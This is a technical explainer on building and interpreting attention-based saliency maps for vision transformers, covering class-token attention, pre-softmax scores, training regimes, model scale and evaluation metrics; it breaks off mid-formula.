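# Attention-based saliency maps for vision transformers: how to make them and what they show

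## What can be read from a vision transformer as a map

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network for images. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the vectors exchange information through an operation called attention. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design from networks for text and showed that, given enough training images, it could match or beat the convolutional networks that dominated image recognition at the time.

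A saliency map is any heat map over an image meant to show which parts matter in the model's computation. Attention can be drawn as such a map because it produces a number for every pair of patches, and each patch has a fixed place in the image. Some people use these maps to find objects in unlabelled images, while others use them to check what a classifier relied on when it processed, for example, a breast scan. A map can serve one purpose well and the other badly, so it helps to know exactly which number the colours represent.

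### One image through the model

The model ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches, divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear projection maps these values to a vector, which in ViT-Base also happens to have 768 entries. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each slot in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours.

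A patch token is the vector that represents one patch inside the model. The sequence also includes a class token, usually written CLS, which does not correspond to any patch and brings the total to 197 tokens. The classifier at the end of the model takes only the class token's final vector as input, so information can affect the answer only if it reaches that token.

ViT-Base has 12 layers, and each layer runs 12 attention heads side by side. A head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so gives it a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, gloss the query as the information a patch seeks, the key as a description of what it offers, and the value as the content that moves when another token attends to it. The gloss is loose, but the arithmetic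 is exact. The head takes the dot product of a query and a key and divides it by √64 = 8, which gives the raw score of that pair. Softmax then exponentiates the raw scores of one query and divides each by their sum. The results are the attention weights, all positive and adding up to one. Finally the head sums the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$
Y=\underbrace{\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\underbrace{QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}}_{\text{raw scores } S}\Big)}_{\text{attention weights } A}\;V
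$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the 197 queries, keys and values, respectively, and d is 64. S and A are 197 by 197 matrices in which row i corresponds to the query of token i.

The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, mixes them with another learned matrix, and adds the result to each token's previous vector (the residual connection). A small two-layer network (the MLP) then processes each token separately, and the layer adds the MLP's output in the same way. After the twelfth layer, the classifier turns the class token into one score per class.

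### The places where a map can start

A heat map needs one number per patch. The most common source is the row of A that belongs to the class token. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) gives worked code for this image and patch size. The code takes the class token's row from each head's attention weights in the last layer, drops the token's weight on itself, arranges the remaining 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid, and enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels. Smooth outlines in the finished picture come from the enlargement, because the model supplies only one number for each 16-pixel square.

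The same row of S gives a raw-score map. The usual names don't clearly distinguish this map from the one taken after softmax. Gosthipaty and Paul call the values after softmax "attention scores", *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) calls S the "scaled pre-attention matrix", and the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) writes the class token's attention map as a query-key product without softmax. Within a single head, both maps rank the patches in the same order because softmax preserves order, but the choice matters when averaging heads or summing the values inside a region.

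Softmax also discards the absolute level of the raw scores. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttentionViz* that adding the same constant to all of a query's raw scores leaves its weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. A patch whose raw score is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one whose score is higher by 3 gets about 20 times. With 197 tokens, an even spread would give each about half a per cent. A bright patch in an attention map therefore has a higher raw score than the other tokens in that image, but its colour doesn't show an absolute level that can be compared with another image.

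Maps can also be made directly from Q, K or V. A key-similarity map compares the patches' keys with one another and doesn't use the queries. Rawlekar and colleagues also compare queries with one another and values with one another. A key-similarity map shows how the model's vectors group the patches, but the model doesn't compute these similarities itself, since the formula above never multiplies two keys together. By the algebra in Yeh and colleagues, adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's raw scores by the same constant, so the attention weights don't change. The dot products between keys do change, so two models could have identical attention and different key-similarity maps.

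The remaining starting points are rollout and gradient methods. Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace the final class token back to the patches. Gradient methods weight A by how much the score of a chosen class changes with it.

An attention weight does not measure influence. The head multiplies the weight by a value vector, so a token with a short value vector contributes little even if its weight is large. The residual connection also carries each token's old content forward regardless of the weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image. By the twelfth layer, a patch token therefore contains information from other patches, and attention to it is no longer attention to its original 256 pixels alone.

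The patches' queries in the last layer cannot have influenced the answer, because they affect only the final patch tokens, which the classifier does not use. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 13 explanation methods and found that the final patch tokens of ViT-B/16 receive no gradient from the class score, so they had to take their gradient-based maps from an earlier point in the last layer.

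### Three questions

It is easiest to keep the maps apart by the question that each one can answer.

| Question | Map usually offered | What it is made from |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the object? | Key-similarity map; often also the class token's attention map | Keys compared with keys; the class token's row of A |
| Where did attention go? | Attention map, raw-score map, rollout | One row of A or S; the product of A over the layers |
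| What did the output depend on? | Attention map weighted by gradients | A together with the gradient of one class score |

A map's localisation is how well it covers the object, and its faithfulness is how well it shows what the output depends on. If a classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and localise the boat poorly.

The class token's attention and the patches' keys also differ in how accurately they locate objects. In *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) used a single model to draw boxes around objects in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. Boxes from the class token's attention were correct in 45.8 per cent of the images, even with the best head picked over the whole dataset, while boxes from the patches' keys were correct in 61.9 per cent. So the model held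 information about the object's location that the attention map did not show. Rawlekar and colleagues attribute this to the class token's role of summarising the whole image, including context and texture.

Inferring what a decision depends on from attention is no safer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) cites Jain and Wallace's earlier finding that attention weights in recurrent networks for text were often unfaithful to the decision. A simpler obstacle for ViTs is that the last layer computes its attention before the classifier produces any class score, so the attention map of a picture with a cat and a dog is the same whether one asks about "cat" or "dog". *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, therefore separates last-layer attention from methods that use gradients to produce a map for one class.

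Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what people look at or mark as relevant, and it is separate from the three questions. *There is More to Attention* (2025) aims for both faithfulness and plausibility, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats success at one as evidence of the other.

### Four ways to train the same network

All plain ViTs share the forward pass above, but the weights look a good deal different depending on how the model was trained. Four training regimes recur in the literature on these maps.

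Supervised training uses labeled images to adjust the model so that it predicts each image's label from the class token. DeiT III is a widely used family of models trained this way.

DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), is trained without labels. A student network receives large and small crops of an image and learns to reproduce a teacher network's output for the large crops. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. Although the class token has no class to predict, its last-layer attention outlines objects. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are later models in the same family. DINOv3 adds a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those from an earlier stage of training. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) explains that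 this loss was added because long training had made the patch outputs drift towards the class token and lose local detail.

Masked autoencoders (MAE) hide most of the patches, typically three quarters, and learn to reconstruct the missing pixels from the rest. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures, so that matching pictures and captions get similar vectors and mismatched ones do not.

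How well an attention map picks out objects depends partly on how the model was trained. *Teaching Matters* (2022) kept the patches that held 60 per cent of the class token's attention and measured their overlap with hand-drawn object masks at every layer. The supervised and CLIP models did much worse than the self-supervised ones in the later layers, but the difference was smaller in the early and middle layers. MAE's overlaps were comparable with DINO's, so the ability is not unique to DINO's training method. Newer models can also produce maps with artefacts. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) averaged attention maps over the ImageNet validation images and found artefacts in DeiT III, CLIP and DINOv2. These artefacts come from high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with far longer vectors than the rest. The comparison also includes a version of DINOv2 with registers, extra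 tokens without a patch that take over the role of the high-norm tokens.

### Yardsticks

Attention mass in a box is the share of a map's total that falls inside a given region. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, writes it as

$$
\operatorname{Mass}(M)=\frac{\sum_{j\in M} a_j}{\sum_{j} a_j}
$$

where a_j is the attention on patch j and M is the set of patches in the region. For a class-token map the lower sum runs over the 196 patches, since the token's weight on itself has no place in the picture. A perfectly even map scores the region's share of the image area, and this is the number to beat.

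That baseline depends on how the object is marked. In the ImageNet photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, the box around the object filled on average 59 per cent of the image, and the object's exact outline filled 18 per cent. They tested Grad-CAM, a gradient-based map first designed for convolutional networks, on ViT-B/16. Its brightest point fell inside the box in 93 per cent of the images, where a random point would do so in about 61 per cent, but only 56 per cent of its total brightness lay within the outline. Rollout's brightest point fell inside the box in 64 per cent of the images, hardly better than chance, although rollout was the most stable of all the methods on that model under small changes to the input.

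Papers define the quantity in slightly different ways, so their figures are seldom directly comparable. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) divides the attention on the object by the attention on the background, using masks instead of boxes. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) divides the attention on an object by the object's area, so that large objects do not score well just because of their size. Rescaling also affects the score. Nishankar and colleagues stretch every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, and subtracting the minimum raises the share of any region that was already brighter than average.

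CorLoc ("correct localisation") is the share of images in which a predicted box matches a true object box. Siméoni and colleagues count a match when the intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, exceeds 0.5. A box that contains the whole object but has more than twice its area fails. An image counts as correct if the box matches any one of its objects. CorLoc measures the whole procedure, including thresholding the map, picking a connected region and drawing a box around it, so a better threshold can raise the score while the map stays the same.

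Researchers usually measure a map's faithfulness with a perturbation test, in which they remove patches in the order the map ranks them and record how the model's output changes.

Gaze agreement measures how closely a map matches records of where people looked. High agreement shows only that the map is plausible. *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers* (2023) measured the overlap between attention and the fixations of human drivers, and used a training loss that brings the two closer. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) selected which parts of an image to give a classifier, using either DINO's attention maps or maps from UNISAL, a model trained to predict human fixations. DINO's maps guided the classifier better overall, but they also exposed more of the image, which may account for some of the advantage.

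### The order of work

The purpose of a map has to be clear first, because it determines which signal to use and how to test the map. Someone who wants boxes around objects can start with the keys, whether or not the model ever used the grouping. Explaining why the model answered "toucan" requires a method that involves the score for "toucan".

A map of class-token attention requires a model with a class token that attends to the whole image. Many newer vision transformers don't have one, and Nishankar and colleagues could compute rollout on only one of their seven transformer models.

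The map also depends on the choice of layer and heads. ViT-B/16 produces 144 attention matrices for one image, about 5.6 million weights, and a single heat map shows 196 of them. Averaging the last layer's heads is convenient, but there is little other reason to make it the default. On 4,000 images from the COCO collection, Rawlekar and colleagues found that 4 of the 12 heads in the last layer did not track objects, while many heads in layers 8 to 10 did. It is safer to look at each head separately before merging them, and to choose the layer and heads using different images from those used for the results.

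The next step is to clean the map, mainly to deal with high-norm tokens in the background. This should happen before any rescaling, because one extreme patch can make the rest of the map a single dark shade. The last step is to test the map, using boxes or masks for a claim about objects and perturbation for a claim about the model's answer. A random or uniform map should go through the same test as a baseline, because a score such as 64 per cent can look good when there is nothing to compare it with.

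## Reading the class token's attention weights

"The attention map" of a vision transformer usually means the class token's row of attention weights in the last layer. Drawing it takes a few lines of code, but most of those lines involve a choice that changes the resulting image.

### From a row of weights to a mask

The last layer is the default because its class token feeds the classifier directly. The map has to leave out the class token's weights on itself and on any registers. The remaining weights add up to less than one, sometimes much less. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) reports that in the largest DINOv2 model with registers, 55 per cent of the class token's last-layer attention goes to the registers and only 40 per cent to the patches. A map of the patches alone doesn't show that the other 60 per cent is missing.

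A larger input or smaller patches give a finer grid than the usual 14 by 14. Caron and colleagues made their well-known pictures from 480-pixel images with 8-pixel patches, which gives 3,601 tokens and a 60 by 60 grid.

In DINO, different heads pick out different objects or parts, so averaging them can blur two objects together, while using a single head can miss one of them. The survey *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to choose a head. One is to use the same head for every image, picking the one that scores best over a whole dataset, which requires annotated images. The other is to choose, for each image, the head whose mask overlaps most with the other heads' masks. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* instead takes the maximum over heads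 at each patch, so a patch is highlighted if even one head attends to it strongly.

The plain mean over heads can work slightly better than more selective ways of combining them. Rammohan and colleagues used the attention of DINOv2's ViT-G (1.1 billion parameters) to crop dog photographs that had misleading backgrounds, then measured a classifier's accuracy on the crops. It was 86.3 per cent with the mean over all 24 heads, 85.7 with the mean of the six most concentrated heads, and 85.0 with the maximum over heads. The six-head map looked sharper, with 72 per cent of its attention on the top tenth of the patches against 50 per cent for the full mean, but it worked slightly worse. Averaging probably does more harm in models whose heads differ more. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) found that adding a region-matching loss made the heads attend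 to more varied regions than in DINO.

Rows other than the class token's are also usable. The same paper drew DINO's maps with a patch in the middle of the image as the query, and the maps showed the foreground object even when that patch lay in the background. *Teaching Matters* averaged the rows of all the patches and got masks comparable with the class token's. For CLIP, the averaged rows did much better than the class token's row in the final layer.

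Enlarging the grid to the size of the image by repeating each value over its square shows the true resolution, which bilinear interpolation hides.

To turn the map into a mask, Caron and colleagues keep a fixed share of the attention mass. The procedure sorts the patches from the highest weight to the lowest and keeps the first k of them, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

$$
\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_{(i)} \;\ge\; 0.6 \sum_{j} a_j
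$$

Here a₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest weight. The rule keeps fewer patches when the map is more concentrated. If the map is perfectly even, the mask covers 60 per cent of the image. Rammohan and colleagues found that in ViT-S, the smallest DINOv2 model, a tenth of the patches held 48 per cent of the attention on ImageNet photographs and a quarter held 74 per cent. The mask would therefore typically cover between a tenth and a quarter of the picture.

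### What min-max scaling hides

Plotting code often applies min-max scaling, which stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Suppose half of the 196 patches have a weight of 0.0061 and the other half 0.0041, so the first group gets about one and a half times as much attention as the second. After scaling, the first group is fully bright and the second is black, as it would be if it had received no attention.

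Attention in real maps is spread more evenly than it looks. Rammohan and colleagues computed a normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the attention is on one patch and 1 when it is perfectly even. DINOv2's ViT-S scored 0.92 on ImageNet, and its attention was the most concentrated of the four DINOv2 sizes.

Scaling before thresholding also changes the mask. In the example above, the brighter half holds 60 per cent of the mass, and the mask keeps all of that half. After the minimum is subtracted, the brighter half holds all the remaining mass, and the same rule keeps only three fifths of that half, chosen arbitrarily among equal patches. Scaling each head separately before averaging causes a similar problem, because a nearly flat head then affects the average as much as a concentrated one. It is safer to compute masks and shares from the original weights, and to colour the picture in multiples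 of the even share (here 1/196), with the same scale for every image.

### DINO and the question of labels

Caron and colleagues introduced the 60 per cent mask to test whether DINO's maps outline objects. They took the best head of each model, computed masks for the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, and measured the masks' intersection over union with the hand-drawn outlines.

| Model | Random weights | Supervised | DINO |
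|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 16-pixel patches | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S, 8-pixel patches | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

The column for random weights is the most important because it gives the baseline. An untrained network scores about 22, since a large mask is bound to overlap with something. Supervised training adds 5 points with large patches and 2 with small ones, while DINO adds more than 20. DINO's 45.9 is still a modest overlap, and it comes from a head chosen because it scored well.

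DINO's particular recipe is not essential. In an appendix, three other self-supervised methods on the same network have overlaps of 46.3 (MoCo-v2), 47.8 (BYOL) and 46.8 (SwAV). (The appendix gives the share of mass kept as 80 per cent, which differs from the main text, but the figures for random, supervised and DINO weights are identical in both, so one of the percentages is probably a slip.) A better map does not necessarily mean a better classifier. BYOL had the highest overlap of these methods but lower ImageNet accuracy than DINO, and the supervised model had the worst map but the highest accuracy.

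Rammohan and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models intended to differ only in whether they were trained with labels. DeiT-S/16, which used labels, and DINO's ViT-S/16, which did not, share an architecture and were both trained on ImageNet-1K. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, 68.9 per cent of DINO's attention fell inside the box around the bird, compared with 39.4 per cent of DeiT's. The brightest point fell inside the box in 93.9 per cent of images for DINO and 15.7 per cent for DeiT. On ImageNet, the shares of attention inside the box were 68.1 per cent for DINO and 44.2 per cent for DeiT.

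One explanation is that a supervised network attends to the background because it uses the background to make predictions. Dahou Djilali, McGuinness and O'Connor (2023) suggest in the supplement to *Vision Transformers are Inherently Saliency Learners* that spurious correlations make supervised maps coarser. If so, the poor map would accurately show the network's reliance on those correlations.

*Keep It SimPool* (2023) gives a reason to doubt this. In a standard vision transformer, the class token condenses all the patches into one vector for the classifier, gradually, over all the layers. SimPool replaces this process, called pooling, with a single attention-based step at the end of the network. With the same ImageNet-1K labels, a ViT-S then produces maps that follow object boundaries, and does so with better accuracy. The paper reports that these maps are at least as good as those of self-supervised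 models. The labels therefore do not prevent a clean map. However, the paper compares two different kinds of map, since the baseline map is the class token's mean attention and the SimPool map comes from the new pooling step. Getting a SimPool map from an ordinary supervised model requires retraining it.

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, had already described a conflict in the class token's job. In a standard ViT, the same weights have to guide the exchange between patches and also summarise the image for the classifier. Their model, CaiT, separates the two. The patches first go through ordinary layers without any class token. The model then freezes the patch vectors and adds a class token, and a few class-attention layers, typically two, update that token alone. Each head in these layers computes one row of weights,

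$$
a=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{class}}\,K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d/h}}\right)
$$

where d is the length of a token's vector, h is the number of heads, and K holds the keys of the class token and all the patches. To draw the map one drops the class token's own entry and reshapes the rest, as before. The maps are easier to interpret than those of a standard ViT, because these layers do nothing except gather information for the classifier, and because the patch vectors stay the same from one class-attention layer to the next. Touvron and colleagues report that the first of the two layers brings most of the gain in accuracy, which is a reason to look at its map and not only at the last one. Their evidence for the conflict itself is also about accuracy: inserting the class token later improved the classifier.

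Changing the rest of the architecture can also improve the maps. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) trained a transformer called CRATE on ordinary labelled classification and found that its best head outlined objects much more cleanly than the best head of a supervised ViT. *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction* (2022) replaced self-attention in another ImageNet classifier. On about a thousand photographs, the new maps were closer to the eye fixations of 15 people than the original self-attention maps, which tended to highlight irrelevant background.

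These results narrow Caron and colleagues' finding. Supervised training gives poor class-token maps in a standard ViT, and most people download a standard ViT trained this way. High-norm tokens may be part of the reason. In the larger DINOv2 models without registers, the brightest point also misses the object in more than 80 per cent of images, and Rammohan and colleagues connect these misses with high-norm tokens in the background.

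### Larger models, worse maps

The main finding of *A²* is that the last-layer maps of self-supervised models get worse as the models grow. Rammohan and colleagues averaged the class token's attention over heads and measured the share inside the annotated boxes, or their union if an image had several, on 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 5,794 Waterbirds images. They also recorded the hit rate, the share of images in which the brightest point falls inside a box. The six model families include iBOT, which combines DINO's teacher and student with masked patches, and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

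| Family | Smallest and largest model | Mass in box, Waterbirds (%) | Hit rate, Waterbirds (%) | Mass in box, ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 | 68.9 → 64.9 | 93.9 → 93.4 | 68.1 → 65.9 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-S, ViT-G | 82.0 → 60.8 | 94.7 → 81.9 | 74.5 → 67.6 |
| DINOv3 | ViT-S/16, ViT-7B/16 | 76.7 → 57.7 | 91.3 → 79.8 | 72.3 → 64.9 |
| iBOT | ViT-S/16, ViT-L/16 | 69.6 → 55.7 | 90.9 → 90.2 | 67.5 → 58.3 |
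| MAE | ViT-B/16, ViT-H/14 | 47.4 → 37.7 | 87.9 → 45.1 | 55.1 → 50.3 |
| OpenCLIP | ViT-B/16, ViT-g/14 | 48.0 → 52.2 | 16.6 → 58.5 | 52.5 → 55.6 |

DINOv3 covers the widest range of model sizes, from 21 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and its Waterbirds score falls by 19 points across that range. The decline is not perfectly regular, since on ImageNet DINOv3's ViT-B, with 86 million parameters, did better than the smaller ViT-S. In the DINO and iBOT families, the hit rate hardly changes as the models grow, which means the peak stays on the bird while more of the remaining attention falls outside it.

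CLIP models follow no consistent trend. On Waterbirds, OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 had a hit rate of 81.5 per cent, while OpenAI's CLIP had 17.2 per cent. The two models have the same architecture and objective but were trained on different collections of captioned images. A map published for "CLIP" therefore may not apply to another CLIP model.

Averaging over more heads does not seem to fully explain the decline. ViT-G has 24 heads and ViT-S has 6, but the other ways of merging heads described above did not improve the crops. High-norm tokens do not fully explain the decline either, because it appears in the table's DINOv2 figures, which come from the versions with registers. Without registers, the gap between ViT-S and ViT-G on Waterbirds grows from 21 points to 37.

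In DINOv2 with registers, the large models locate objects best before the last layer. ViT-S and ViT-B have their best map in the last layer, but ViT-L peaks at layer 21 of 24 and ViT-G at layer 32 of 40, and both then lose 12 to 13 points on Waterbirds. In ViT-G, the registers' share of the class token's attention rises from 41 to 55 per cent over the same layers. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that the two changes are linked.

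Rammohan and colleagues then tested whether an earlier layer gives more useful crops. For each model they chose the layer with the most attention inside the ImageNet boxes and used it on five other image sets with misleading backgrounds. They measured the classifier's accuracy on the worst group or class. When the chosen layer was not the last one, accuracy rose in 40 of 60 cases, fell in 19 and stayed the same in one. The largest MAE model gained the most. Moving from its last layer (31, counting from zero) to layer 18 added 23.5 points on Waterbirds and 21.0 on a set of animal photographs. For DINO's ViT-S, moving back one layer made four of the five results worse. An earlier layer is therefore worth trying in a large model, but probably not in a small one.

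A small model can also select the crops for a large one. On Waterbirds, with one crop per image and ViT-G as the classifier's feature extractor, accuracy on the worst group was 94.4 per cent when ViT-S selected the crop and 89.9 per cent when ViT-G did. Across the five model families, the smallest model's last layer did better than the largest model's best layer in 16 of 25 comparisons.

Waterbirds makes these maps look somewhat better than they are, because most of its birds sit near the centre. With ViT-G's features, a larger, fixed crop from the centre reached 94.9 per cent without any attention map. But the maps do follow the bird. On the 58 images with the bird furthest from the centre, a ViT-S classifier got 91.4 per cent right with attention-guided crops and 84.5 per cent with centre crops.

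Another of their tests shows that attention can locate a person without highlighting the feature needed for classification. The task was to tell whether a person in a portrait had blond hair, but the default attention fell on the face or the lower body. For blond men, the hardest group, crops from that map gave 23.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 31.1 per cent for the whole image. Accuracy rose to 66.1 per cent after the researchers trained a small add-on network to shift the attention to the hair.

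### Patch size and human gaze

Dahou Djilali and colleagues asked whether the attention maps of pretrained vision transformers resemble maps of where people look. They found reasonable agreement after smoothing the maps with a small number of convolutional filters, and fair agreement without it. Their supplement, *Vision Transformers are Inherently Saliency Learners (Supplementary materials)* (2023), gives results for DINO's models on SALICON, where mouse movements over a blurred picture stand in for eye movements. The first column below gives the linear correlation between the two maps, computed over pixels. The other columns are from Rammohan and colleagues.

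| DINO model | Correlation with SALICON, raw attention | Mass in box, Waterbirds (%) | Mass in box, ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 0.80 | 68.9 | 68.1 |
| ViT-S/8 | 0.71 | 75.7 | 72.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| ViT-B/8 | 0.77 | 67.1 | 67.7 |

With smaller patches, more attention falls inside the boxes, but the maps agree less with human gaze. ViT-B is slightly better than ViT-S on gaze and slightly worse on boxes. Larger patches also match gaze better on MIT300, a set of recorded eye fixations, where ViT-S scores 0.70 with 16-pixel patches and 0.65 with 8-pixel ones. They are not better on every measure in the supplement.

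Dahou Djilali and colleagues suggest that small patches overestimate saliency because there are more of them. That can't be the full explanation, since a linear correlation does not change when all values increase by the same amount or factor. The maps must also differ in shape.

A strip of ten cells shows how this can happen. The object fills cells 2 to 5, and people look mostly at its head, in cell 2. Gaze maps are blurred, so this one has 20 per cent of its mass in cell 1, which is background, 60 per cent in cell 2 and 20 per cent in cell 3. One attention map has 25 per cent of its mass in each of the object's four cells. All of its mass lies in the box, but its correlation with the gaze map is only 0.44. A second attention map has 25, 50 and 25 per cent in cells 1, 2 and 3. A quarter of its mass lies outside the box, but its correlation with the gaze map is 0.98.

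The share of attention inside a box depends only on how much attention crosses the border, and small patches let a map follow that border closely. Correlation with gaze also depends on how attention is spread inside the object. It is higher for maps with soft blobs around faces and other small regions, which coarse patches produce by default. The smoothing results partly support this explanation. Smoothing cuts the difference between the patch sizes from 0.09 to 0.04 for ViT-S but leaves it at 0.04 for ViT-B. The two studies also used different pictures, so patch size may not explain all of the disagreement.

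Overlap with an object's outline, unlike attention mass inside a box, penalises a mask for leaving out part of the object. Caron and colleagues' overlap scores on PASCAL VOC were slightly lower with 8-pixel patches (44.7) than with 16-pixel ones (45.9), even though smaller patches score higher on mass inside boxes.

DINO's attention resembles human gaze in more than its preference for objects. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* cites earlier work in which DINO's attention singled out the odd item in artificial displays, as people's attention does, while deep networks trained to predict gaze failed to. These results concern plausibility, not faithfulness. For a comparison with gaze, 16-pixel patches and some smoothing are a sensible start. A small self-supervised model with small patches and no smoothing is a better choice for boxes,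 judging by these figures.

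## Reading the scores before softmax

Attention maps often look poor because one or two patches take up most of the colour range. Some researchers therefore plot the raw scores instead, which are the scaled dot products that softmax turns into weights. For a single head, the two maps are much more similar than they look.

### What softmax changes

Let s_j be the raw score of token j for one query, and a_j its attention weight. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

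$$
\log a_j = s_j-\log\sum_k e^{s_k}
$$

The last term is the same for every token because the sum runs over all of them. A log weight is therefore the raw score minus a constant that depends only on the query. So for one head and one query, the two maps rank the patches identically and differ only in contrast. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves a related result, that multiplying all the scores by a positive number makes the weights more or less concentrated, as changing a temperature would.

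If a program returns only the weights, their logarithms give the raw-score map up to a constant, except where a tiny weight has been rounded to zero.

The maps differ when someone rescales them for display, averages several heads or queries, or multiplies them by gradients. Two examples with invented scores show the effects of rescaling and averaging.

If a query gives four patches the raw scores 4, 3, 1 and 0, their softmax weights are about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. Adding a fifth patch with a score of 8 gives that patch a weight of 0.97 and lowers the first patch's weight from 0.70 to 0.018, although the first patch's score is still 4. After min-max scaling, the first patch has a brightness of 0.5 in the raw-score map but only 0.018 in the attention map, where it looks black.

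The weights of the first four patches keep their ratios, so the first is still 2.7 times the second. Leaving out the fifth patch and dividing the other weights by their sum restores 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01 exactly. If one background patch spoils a map, you can fix the map by removing that patch and renormalising, without extracting the raw scores.

Averaging over heads can change the ranking itself. Suppose two heads score the same three patches as follows.

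| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, head A | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Raw scores, head B | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Average raw score | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average weight | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The middle patch ranks first by average score and last by average weight. Both averages are valid. By the formula above, averaging raw scores amounts to averaging log weights, which ranks the patches by the geometric mean of their weights, while the usual attention map uses the arithmetic mean. A patch can have a high arithmetic mean if a single head gives it a large weight, but a high geometric mean also requires that the other heads not give it very small weights. The same is true of averages over queries.

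The average weight better shows where attention went, because each head's weights sum to one. The average raw score is closer to a map of agreement between heads. Heads with widely spread scores influence it more, and one very low score can lower a patch's average even if all the other heads favour that patch.

### The level of a raw score is partly arbitrary

The model's output does not depend on the absolute level of the raw scores, even though a score of 8 looks like a strong match and a score of −2 like a mismatch. As the algebra in Yeh and colleagues implies, adding one vector c to every key shifts all the raw scores of a query q by the same amount, q·c/√d, so the weights stay the same. Many transformers contain such a vector, the key bias. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) prove that the key bias has no effect on attention,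 and they test this on trained language models. When they replaced the key biases in every attention module with random numbers between −5 and 5, the accuracy of RoBERTa-large at judging the sentiment of sentences stayed at 96.4 per cent. The same replacement lowered it to 70.1 per cent for the query biases and to 49.1 per cent for the value biases. Replacing the key biases did change the models' final vectors slightly, by about one part in ten thousand or less in absolute value, which Namazifar and colleagues attribute to rounding.

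These were text models, but the algebra does not depend on what the tokens represent. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also find the key bias redundant, and the latter counts one redundant number per layer for each entry of a token's vector. A ViT-Base with key biases therefore has 12 × 768 = 9,216 bias values that could change without affecting any classification, although every raw-score map would shift. Training does not determine the level of the raw scores, because the loss does not depend on it.

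The level, a constant added to every score, does no harm in a map of one head and one query because min-max scaling removes it. It causes problems in raw-score maps that use one colour for positive scores and another for negative ones, and in comparisons of scores between two heads or two images. It also affects maps that multiply the scores by gradients, because it changes each product by a different amount.

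Centring removes the arbitrary part. One subtracts the mean score of the row from every score in it:

$$
\tilde s_j=s_j-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k=\log a_j-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log a_k
$$

where n is the number of tokens. The right-hand side contains only attention weights, so the centred scores cannot reveal anything that the weights do not already contain. In the example, 4, 3, 1 and 0 become 2, 1, −1 and −2, and adding a constant to every key leaves them unchanged. A positive value now means "above this query's average".

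It is better not to divide the scores by their spread as well. Unlike the level, the spread affects how concentrated the attention is and therefore what the model computes. Dividing by it would make a head that attends almost evenly to all patches look as selective as one that attends to only a few.

### Replacing softmax with a sigmoid

The best-known method for making maps from raw attention scores is Attention Guided CAM (Leem and Seo, 2024), which explains the model's score for one class. In the paper's examples, earlier methods highlight isolated spots in plain background and miss the object. Leem and Seo argue that softmax produces these peaks by amplifying locally large scores and suppressing medium ones, and that methods that combine attention over many layers pass the peaks on to the final map.

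Their remedy is to apply a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to each raw score separately. The sigmoid also preserves order, but one patch's value no longer depends on the others. This happens only when making the map, so the model's predictions stay the same. The map for class c is

$$
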